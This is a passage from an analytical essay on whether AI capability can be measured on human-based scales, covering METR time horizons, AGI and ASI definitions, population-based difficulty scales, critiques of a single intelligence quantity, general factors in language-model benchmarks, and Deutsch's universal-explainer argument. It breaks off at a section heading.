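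Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, because METR can add longer tasks. Time is also a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but this does not mean that the model's ability has doubled. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

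The best models' time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, and on coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Results are weaker on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

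METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for the models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of statistical model also matters more when there are few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less.

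The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR's average leaves out failed attempts, and that METR used rough estimates for tasks no tester completed. Including the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who give up would have needed longer than those who finish. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress on these tasks is better established than the level models have reached. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

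A day on METR's scale also differs from a typical day at work, because METR's testers have little background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

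### Where human time stops working as a unit

METR can reduce many of these problems by hiring more testers and building more tasks, but more data cannot remove the limit on how long a person can work on a task. If a horizon of 27 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about 6.2 doublings, or a little under two years, and a 40-year career of 80,000 hours after about 11.5 doublings, or three and a half years. The trend may not last, but if it does, METR will soon need tasks that are too long for any tester to complete.

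Counting the combined hours of a team would not solve this. METR defines a long task as one that people cannot easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in an hour. The tasks at the top of METR's scale are therefore the hardest to divide among a team, so we cannot assume that 200 people would finish in one year a task that would take one person 200 years.

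Some tasks may have no human completion time because no person could ever complete them. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. To place such a task on METR's scale, we would need to know how long a person takes to find the proof, which we can observe only if somebody finds it. We would see only failed attempts whether the proof would take a mathematician 300 years or no mathematician could ever find it. An expert could guess the time, but the task's position on the scale would then depend on the expert's opinion.

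### Levels and definitions with no upper end

Named levels also don't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform, and "Superhuman" is the highest level. Suppose a million adults have some skill and their ability follows a bell curve. "Competent" begins at the mean, "Expert" 1.3 standard deviations above it and "Exceptional" 2.3 above it. "Superhuman" begins above the best of the million, at about 4.8, and has no defined upper limit. It could cover a much larger range of ability than all the lower levels together, or hardly any if the best person is already close to perfect.

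The levels still serve their main purpose, which is to check whether a system has caught up with ordinary workers or experts. *Pathways to AGI* credits Morris and colleagues with separating narrow superhuman systems from general ones, but notes that they do not say which tasks should count or how testers should sample them. Adding levels above "Superhuman" would help only if somebody could define them without using percentages of people.

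Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI deliberately limits the maximum score to 100%. It covers ten abilities, each worth at most 10 points. These come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from a century of testing. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, but none for storing new long-term memories. A successor that was far better at mathematics would gain no points for that improvement.

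This cap makes sense for deciding whether a machine is as versatile as a well-educated adult. Without it, superhuman mathematical ability could make up for an inability to remember anything new. But under the cap, an AGI that only just qualifies and a superintelligence would both score 100%.

Genewein and colleagues deal with the problem by defining ASI against a much stronger human standard, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. That is enough people to staff an entire specialized research field or a large corporation, and 20,000 of them would do 200,000 years of work in that time. They chose a group partly because a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a collective.

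This standard is more informative than "smarter than any human", because the history of science shows roughly what a research field can do in a decade, but nobody can hire 20,000 experts for ten years to provide a test score. A machine could also pass the standard by any margin, and Genewein and colleagues do not try to divide the range above it. They also do not name the range between AGI and ASI, where a system might match human experts at a broad set of tasks without exceeding them.

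Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that does not need a fixed group of experts. A system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. This could be much harder to meet, since people may be able to contribute to an AI's work long after it has surpassed them. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition partly because readers might conclude that people no longer matter, even though people would still be needed to put the machine's work to uses they value.

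Genewein and colleagues allow the experts only the technology of 2010 because human performance is otherwise a "moving target". METR's scale illustrates the problem, since its human testers generally have the same tools as the AI agents. If the testers also had AI assistants that let them finish every task in a quarter of the time, all models' time horizons would fall by a factor of four even though no model had become worse. Fixing the tools at a given date prevents this, but over time it becomes harder to find people used to working without newer ones.

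### Reasons to keep measuring AI against humans

Many people who use these scales don't need to know how far intelligence could extend. An employer who wants to automate a job needs to know whether a machine can do it as well as the employees, so it matters little if the scale stops somewhere above the best employee. A risk assessor may want to know whether a model can do something dangerous that now requires a skilled team. Romero and colleagues consider comparisons with people critical for both purposes, particularly because policymakers and the public already have a sense of what humans can do.

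Cotra, who works at METR, calls time horizons the most useful framework she knows for making benchmark results intuitive. Most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in a day, but not of what a score of 60% on an unfamiliar test means.

A scale that compares AI systems only with one another would also have a problem, because its reference group would change whenever companies released new models. Romero and colleagues call this group a "very volatile" reference point. A scale can instead take its unit from humans without stopping at the human level, as horsepower did with the horse, provided there is another way to measure systems beyond that level.

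### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues try to build such scales with ADeLe, an existing framework for rating what a question demands from whoever answers it. Eleven of its 18 dimensions are abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long it takes.

The method starts with questions that have human results. Romero and colleagues use text-only questions from two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), a public set of reasoning tests (ICAR), a health study of British adults (UK Biobank) and a language-model test set that people have also answered (ReliabilityBench). A language model then rates each question's demand on every dimension from 0 to 5 or higher, using written descriptions of the levels.

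The next step is to estimate how many people worldwide could answer the question. One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast he walks if each pace is 0.80 meters. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds who took the test got it right. Romero and colleagues give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the students, and ask what percentage of the world's population would succeed. The model has to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and what people have forgotten since school.

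The question's level is then −log*_B*(*p*), where *p* is the estimated share. If the model answered 10% for the walking question and the base *B* were 10, the level would be 1. To find the base for each dimension, Romero and colleagues select the questions whose highest demand is on that dimension, calculate the average difficulty in powers of ten at each rated level, and fit a straight line. If the line has slope *m*, the base is 10*ᵐ*.

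The bases differ widely. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes, the base is about 32, so each extra level divides the share of people who succeed by 32. The base is about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Using 10 for every scale would therefore make a three-level lead in comprehension look as impressive as one in attention, although it is much more common among people.

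Romero and colleagues tested the accuracy of the language models' estimates by telling the models how one subgroup had done, such as younger people or the students of one country, and asking them to predict the result for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points from assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

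On TIMSS, the models' errors averaged 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the obvious guess, and their predictions followed the true order of difficulty less closely. Their predictions were moderately correlated with the real results for a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries (about 0.59), but almost uncorrelated (0.02) for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent the whole world.

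The estimates are also hardest to check at the upper levels. With a base of 10, one person in 100,000 can answer a level-5 question. The largest sample behind the ICAR data had about 145,000 people, so it would contain one or two such people. Above that level, the share of people who succeed is essentially an unchecked estimate from a language model.

The scale reaches the limit of the human population at level 9.9, because log₁₀(8,200,000,000) ≈ 9.9. This corresponds to an IQ of about 195, the best person in 8.2 billion. A different base gives the same limit a different number. With the calibrated bases, the limit is at about level 6.6 for volume, 8 for attention, 50 for comprehension and 99 for spatial reasoning. Even level 99 would only mean that the system could do something that one living person can do.

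The scale also has a problem near the bottom. The world's population includes babies and people with severe cognitive decline, so Romero and colleagues warn that their "human level" may be easier to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults. This is not an error, since the scale can show where any particular group stands, but "above human level" would mean less than many readers expect.

### Which faults can be repaired

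More money and time can improve unrepresentative samples and poor estimates. Romero and colleagues could test more people in the countries where their method fails, and METR could publish the data needed to check whether stronger testers did the harder tasks. Limiting human tools to those available on a fixed date solves most of the moving-target problem. Researchers can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones as long as people can still check the answers, which is often easier than finding them.

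More data cannot extend a ranking of people above the best person alive, or show how long people take to do something that no person can do. A scale can continue beyond those points only if it stops relying on human results there. ADeLe may offer a way to do this, because it describes what a question requires rather than how many people can answer it. Researchers could describe levels 11 and 12 in the same way. They could then test whether those levels predict which AI systems will succeed at new tasks, since they could not check the levels against people.

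Successful predictions would show that the new levels were in the right order. Showing that the step from 11 to 12 was as large as the step from 1 to 2 would be harder. Temperature scales once had a similar problem. The Celsius scale is based on the freezing and boiling points of water, yet it can describe the surface of the Sun, at about 5,500 degrees, because thermodynamics gives a degree the same meaning where water can't exist. Intelligence has no accepted theory of that kind, so Lewis's objection still stands. Candidates include tests of learning efficiency, such as ARC-AGI, and universal intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues use as the theoretical basis for treating AGI and ASI as points on a continuum.

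## The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that human-based scales of intelligence end too soon, and Yudkowsky wants to extend the line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Other critics agree with Bostrom that people wrongly treat the human mind as the measure of all minds, but they reject the idea of a single scale. They argue that minds differ in many separate abilities that nobody can combine into one ranking, so "far above human" has no clear meaning.

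### Kelly's attack on the ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He objects to graphs like the one Bostrom uses in *Superintelligence*, which show intelligence as a single line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels. Anyone who accepts such a graph can easily imagine the line continuing past genius.

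Kelly compares this picture to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans on the top rung. Biologists now draw a branching tree, and Kelly reproduces a circular one by David Hillis, with the earliest life at the center and every living species on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans have all been evolving for the same length of time. He then challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. There is no accepted measure for this, and a squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could.

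The evolutionary comparison is the weaker of the two arguments, since cheetahs and tortoises have also been evolving for equally long, yet cheetahs are faster. The challenge to rank the eight animals is harder to answer, but it shows only that those eight are hard to rank. Other minds might be easier to rank.

Kelly also argues that engineering trade-offs rule out a mind that is best at everything. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs adequately and none very well. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no one machine beats an average person at everything a human body does. This argument is good when weight, money or energy is fixed, but less convincing for software, because a program can call on a chess engine, a calculator and a translator as needed, and adding another tool need not make the others worse. The program still has to choose the right tool, but that is probably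 easier than combining several physical machines into one.

Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of "extra-human" minds, outside human experience but not necessarily above it. One of his supporting claims was that he could find no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources spent on it, was doubling at regular intervals. That claim is out of date, because METR's time horizons now double at regular intervals, but this does not show that a single quantity lies behind the progress. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal metric.

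### What is wrong with "human level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection more carefully. They describe "human-level intelligence" as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

The standard for intelligence shifts because people revise it after machines meet it. Chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but it lost that status when computers mastered it. Some of this revision is reasonable, since people had wrongly assumed that a machine good at chess would be good at other things too.

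The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Researchers could divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, test a system on every type and combine the results. They could even add a rule that gross incompetence at an important task lowers the total. One such model might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that another model, about as plausible, will always give a very different result.

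They call the standard unprincipled because it favors whatever humans happen to do well. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, yet nobody uses them as the benchmark. Humans learn language easily, but they struggle with abstract logic, have small working memories, and soon forget what they have learned.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they count a mind as more general if it can do this across a wider range of goals and environments. Humans are fairly narrow too by this definition, because nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or inside a star. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and any list or weighting of them reflects somebody's choice. Giving simpler environments more weight, as Legg and Hutter do, would be one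 such choice.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles a typical human one and "strange" to the extent that it does not, rather than placing it on a scale. Dogs are more familiar in this sense than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either. An intelligence can be outwardly familiar, by behaving as people do, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. The Turing test checks only for outward familiarity.

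Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a strange intelligence to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to make surprising mistakes even where it excels. Their main example is image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Some can recognize objects in a huge range of conditions, yet mislabel a picture after someone alters it in ways that no human can see. If intelligence were one quantity, a single mistake as gross as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle would place the program far below people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard the mistake as a blind spot, and point out that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They likewise hold that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has any broader ability.

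The philosopher Susan Schneider reached a similar view in "The Global Brain Argument". She describes "savant systems", which exceed people in at least one respect but fall short of ordinary adults in others. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, which could discuss almost any subject but struggled with counting. The name comes from savant syndrome in humans, a label many autistic people dislike. Schneider's broader category of "hyperintelligence" includes both savant systems and superintelligences.

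Schneider reserves the term "strict AGI" for a machine whose behavior on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. To turn a chatbot into a strict AGI, its developers would have to repair its weaknesses and also "dumb down" its superhuman skills. They have little reason to weaken those skills, so AI may never go through a human-like stage. She warns that people who expect such a stage before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

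Someone who believes in a single scale can accept all of this and still hold that a savant system could pass the human level overall with an unusual mix of abilities, just as every climber who reaches a summit passes the three-quarter mark, whatever the route. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### Hanson on "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson objects for a different reason. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks that such broad ability probably requires thousands of good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compares Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

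Hanson parodied the idea in 2011. He imagined a person who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including theorizing about betterness, and soon rules the world. Hanson thinks a theory of intelligence that lets a machine rapidly improve itself is not much more plausible, since "intelligence" mostly means being better at mental tasks. A commenter on Overcoming Bias answered that nothing connects a better cup of tea with a better car, but that it is reasonable to hypothesize a mechanism that supports many kinds of thinking. More working memory, for instance, would help with many mental tasks, which supports the commenter's point. But it would take evidence to show that a few such mechanisms account for most of the differences between minds.

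This criticism concerns how quickly one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world, and it does not imply a low limit on machine ability. In the same Overcoming Bias review, Hanson says he has always found it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks. That comes close to predicting superintelligence, and it does not depend on measuring intelligence on a single scale.

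*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, argues that Bostrom switches between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. The first meaning supports the claim that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI. But the claim that its intelligence would then grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to its current level, seems to require the second meaning.

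A commenter on the post called the question of a single quantity a red herring, because an AI could improve several abilities at once. The mathematics supports this. Suppose ability *x* grows at the rate *ay* and ability *y* at the rate *bx*, so that each speeds up the other. Both eventually grow exponentially, at the rate √(*ab*), although no single variable represents intelligence. This result assumes that the abilities strongly reinforce each other, and Hanson disputes that real abilities do.

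### Being better at everything

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition does not describe intelligence as a single quantity, and anyone can check it one domain at a time. When the computer scientist Ernest Davis attributed to Bostrom the view that intelligence has a well-defined, one-dimensional value, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, made a similar point. It replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom's actual claims are weaker.

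The invented scores below show how one mind can be better than another without any overall scale. Each score is the percentage of problems a mind solves.

| Task | Mind A | Mind B | Mind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 60 | 50 |
| Diagnosing illnesses | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| Writing software | 85 | 40 | 80 |
| Interpreting photographs | 80 | 75 | 78 |

A beats both of the others on every task. Economists and mathematicians call this dominance, and it means A ranks first under any set of positive weights. Establishing dominance requires only an ordinal scale for each task.

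B and C cannot be ranked in this way. B is better at theorems and diagnosis, and C is better at software and photographs. With equal weights, C scores 68.25 and B scores 61.25. If theorems and diagnosis count for 40% each and the other two tasks for 10% each, B scores 63.5 and C scores 61.8. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that neither set of weights is the correct one. Their argument applies to B and C but does not affect A's position.

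Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest evaluating models by their generality instead of their "intelligence". They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, without assuming that one underlying capacity produces the results. They also want evaluators to look at how success changes with difficulty, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks, and that choice would decide between B and C.

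Dominance ranks systems but does not measure an overall distance between them, so "A is far above C" has to mean that A is far above C on each task. A fails on 5% of theorems and C on 50%, a tenfold difference, but they are nearly equal on photographs. A is therefore better than C at every task but not *much* better at every task, so it would not meet Bostrom's definition if C were the human. The claim that humans occupy a small part of the possible range also has to be made separately for each task, since the room above human performance may be large in one and tiny in another.

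Dominance also becomes less likely as the list of tasks grows. If A were worse than C at a fifth task, such as comforting a child, it would no longer dominate. Bostrom's wording allows for such exceptions with "virtually all" and "of interest". The second phrase excludes tasks such as communicating with dolphins by echolocation, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention among those humans cannot do. Which tasks count therefore still depends on human interests. This matters more to someone who wants a neutral measure of minds than to someone who wants to know what a machine could do to human affairs.

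### The general factor in people

How often one mind outperforms another at every task depends on whether abilities are correlated. If two minds were equally likely to win each of 20 unrelated tasks, one of them would win all 20 in only about one comparison in 524,000. If minds that did better at one task also tended to do better at the others, such dominance would be common.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. The figure would be about 10% for ten completely unrelated tests and 100% for ten tests of exactly the same thing.

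In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what *g* shows. Yudkowsky says it is evidence, though "pretty weak", against the idea that intelligence consists of many small, separate pieces. He adds that if it did, we might expect some twenty species on Earth, each good at a different aspect of intelligence. Hanson answers that *g* could have other causes, such as brain chemistry that affects every task, or clever people having children with one another.

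Hanson also points out that a general factor would appear even if mental modules varied independently, because most tasks use many modules. For example, suppose the brain has no general ability, only 100 unrelated modules. Each task uses 60 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 60. Two tasks will share about 36 modules, so their scores will have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6. In a set of ten such tests, the largest factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64% of the variation, which is more than it typically does in people.

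Krakauer draws the same distinction between *g* as a statistical summary and *g* as a cause. The summary is well established, and it predicts school and job performance regardless of what produces *g*. Psychologists still disagree about the cause.

### The general factor in AI models

Several teams have looked for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Krakauer analyzed 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and reports an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found a single general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creativity. The table shows the share of variation that the largest factor accounts for in the other three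 studies.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

All three figures are higher than the usual human range, but not every analysis finds one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that identified comprehension, language modeling and reasoning as separate factors. Comprehension, the largest factor, accounted for 33% of the variation the tests shared, though it was moderately correlated with the other two.

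These results weaken one part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case. When a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation, most sensible ways of weighting those five benchmarks will rank the models nearly the same way. Two language models of different quality are therefore usually more like A and B in the table than like B and C.

The figures probably overstate how closely the abilities are connected. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, that models learn from overlapping data, and that companies train with known benchmarks in mind. Height, vocabulary and arithmetic would also be strongly correlated in a group of children aged five to fifteen because all three increase with age, even though height and vocabulary are separate traits.

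Krakauer also divided the models by release date, using four benchmarks. The largest factor's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 onward, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Abilities may be becoming less correlated as models specialize, but the last group had only four models, too few to establish this.

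A more basic limitation is that correlations do not depend on the average level of the scores. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 94 on a text test and 10, 12 and 14 on a picture test. The correlation is perfect, even though all three are excellent with text and terrible with pictures. If people score 50 on both tests, a factor analysis of the models' scores would not show how much the models differ from people. A strong general factor among AI models is therefore compatible with strange intelligence, and it helps to rank the models against one another but not against humans.

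### Whether ability stays uneven

Researchers often call uneven ability "jagged". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), jaggedness is difficult for users because a model that is very good on average can still have pockets of high error that are hard to find in advance. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several forms of jaggedness, including cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones or where more reasoning makes answers less accurate.

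Haznitrama and colleagues found both the general factor and the unevenness. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses points for reopening a box that cannot hold one. The 11 human volunteers scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version without a record of their moves. GPT-5, which did have a record, averaged 0.63 on pictures and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, and its results varied widely across three identical runs. On text, the best models matched or beat people in all three tests. The models had trouble using information they had been given, whereas people mostly had trouble remembering what they had done.

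Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed these particular gaps. But METR's November 2026 results were strong on coding and weaker on judgment, which suggests that newer models are uneven too.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect unevenness to last. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, models training as a limited budget of adjustments that developers' objectives divide among abilities. In this model, more training with the same narrow objective does not necessarily make abilities more even, though adding objectives aimed at neglected abilities can revive them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied a network on an artificial task in which one skill builds on another. The network learned the lower skill unevenly, which partly explained its failures at the higher one.

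However, a machine's abilities can stay uneven even when people are no longer better at anything. Suppose a machine is ten times as good as the best human at one task and half as good at another, on scales where such ratios make sense. If both abilities quadruple, it is forty times as good at the first and twice as good at the second. The ratio between the two is still twenty to one, but the machine is now better than the best human at both tasks.

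Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from theirs. This difference is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but it doesn't mean that some of AI's abilities must stay below the human level. That depends on whether developers can improve the weakest ones and want to. If they succeed, an AI system will become a superintelligence only when its last important weakness disappears, and by then it may have been far above the human range at other tasks for years.

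## The objection that humans can already understand anything

A machine might outperform people at every task and still have only ideas that people could understand. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, argues that no machine could have ideas beyond human understanding. In his view, humans have already crossed the last threshold that matters, so a machine could think faster or remember more but could not have a fundamentally different kind of mind.

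### People as universal explainers

Deutsch makes this argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people lack something that no tool could supply, he thinks the world cannot be explained at all. He considers the idea that only superhumans could explain some realm no more credible than the myth of Persephone.

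Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can explain anything that has an explanation. He thinks this ability arrived in a single jump, which he compares to one in the history of number systems. The Romans needed new symbols to write ever larger numbers, but the digits 0 to 9 can represent any whole number, so no later system could represent more of them. Deutsch guesses that a true AI would make the same jump and therefore be a person, but he assumes this only tentatively because nobody can yet explain the abilities involved.

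The comparison also suggests an objection, because a system can be universal for one class of things without covering a larger class. We can write every whole number with the ten digits, but no finite string of them gives √2 exactly. Deutsch therefore needs a reason to think that humans can reach every explanation.

He gave a fuller defense in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022), where he treats hardware and software separately. On hardware, he says that the brain can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. He argues that even a specialized brain part for love or mathematical insight would be a kind of computer. If someone were born without it, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it.

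On software, Deutsch thinks nearly everyone could learn what the cleverest people know. Patel objected that over a fifth of American adults cannot reliably find the expiry date on a driver's license, and that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that such a common problem must come from people's culture and interests, and that twins might share some unmeasured trait that affects how adults treat them, though he offered no evidence for one. But universality does not depend on this answer, since people could inherit large differences in speed and memory and still eventually understand the same things.

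### What Turing universality proves

Deutsch's hardware argument relies on a 1936 result by Alan Turing, who described an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape includes a description of the other's rules. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do this too. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, these machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure. Deutsch goes further in *Deutsch Files II*, where he says that a computer can mimic any physical object, which would include any superintelligent machine.

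The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the same result in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) to reject the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He compared Turing machines with finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory. An automaton with 100 internal states cannot check whether brackets match if they are nested more than 100 deep, but a Turing machine can check any depth. Computer scientists have found no machine that anyone could build that surpasses Turing machines in the same way, and giving a Turing machine a second tape only makes it faster.

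In a 2012 comment on his blog, Aaronson conjectured that for every AI that can physically exist, there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He added that *k* might be something like 10²⁰.

These numbers matter in practice because a person can follow only so many steps in a lifetime. A single modern AI chip can do a computation of 10¹⁵ steps in about a second. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years. Someone who worked without sleep for 80 years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, or one in every 400,000 of the total. With Aaronson's *k* of 10²⁰, a person would need about 3 trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thinking, which is over 200 times the age of the universe.

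Universality is also too common to explain what is special about people. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbors, is Turing-universal but understands nothing. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons. On his view, apes already have the hardware to understand quantum theory and lack only the right program. The hardware argument therefore cannot show that the human program is the best possible one.

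### Carrying out, finding and understanding

Adding all the whole numbers from 1 to a million, at one addition a second, takes about eleven and a half days. Someone who discovers that the sum is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 then needs only three operations to get 500,000,500,000. Both people reach the same answer, so they are equal in universality, but most people would say that the one who discovered the formula was more intelligent.

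A universal machine can also find things by brute force. For example, it could look for a proof by listing every possible text in order of length and checking each one. But with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters, and most proofs are longer than that. No increase in speed would make this search practical, so mathematicians and machines both need good judgment about what to try. A machine's judgment might be much better than ours. A person could in principle imitate it by running the machine's program by hand, but this would take far too long and would not give the person the same judgment.

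A person can compute an answer without understanding it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person does not understand Chinese, whether or not the whole system does. A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point with the Ackermann function, whose values grow so fast that nobody could write most of them out. With unlimited time and paper, the commenter could compute one of these values and still have no real grasp of it. People can also understand some things without computing them. For example, a student can follow the proof that the Ackermann function always gives an answer without calculating any large values.

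Another commenter points out that Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding, since otherwise he would not need a separate idea of a universal explainer. Turing's theorem therefore cannot prove his conclusion. The conclusion depends on his claim that if humans had a limit no tool could remedy, the world would be inexplicable. That does not follow, because a fact might have a good explanation that some other mind could grasp and humans could not.

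Deutsch would reply that people could add the other mind's abilities to their own. A third commenter accepts this but doubts that the enhanced person could explain the result to their former self. The commenter gives the example that, as a small child, they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic but wouldn't have known why anyone would do so or how it related to anything else. The claim that humans can understand anything is much easier to defend if it includes humans with any possible addition to their brains, but then we can learn little from it about the people alive now.

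### Cognitive closure

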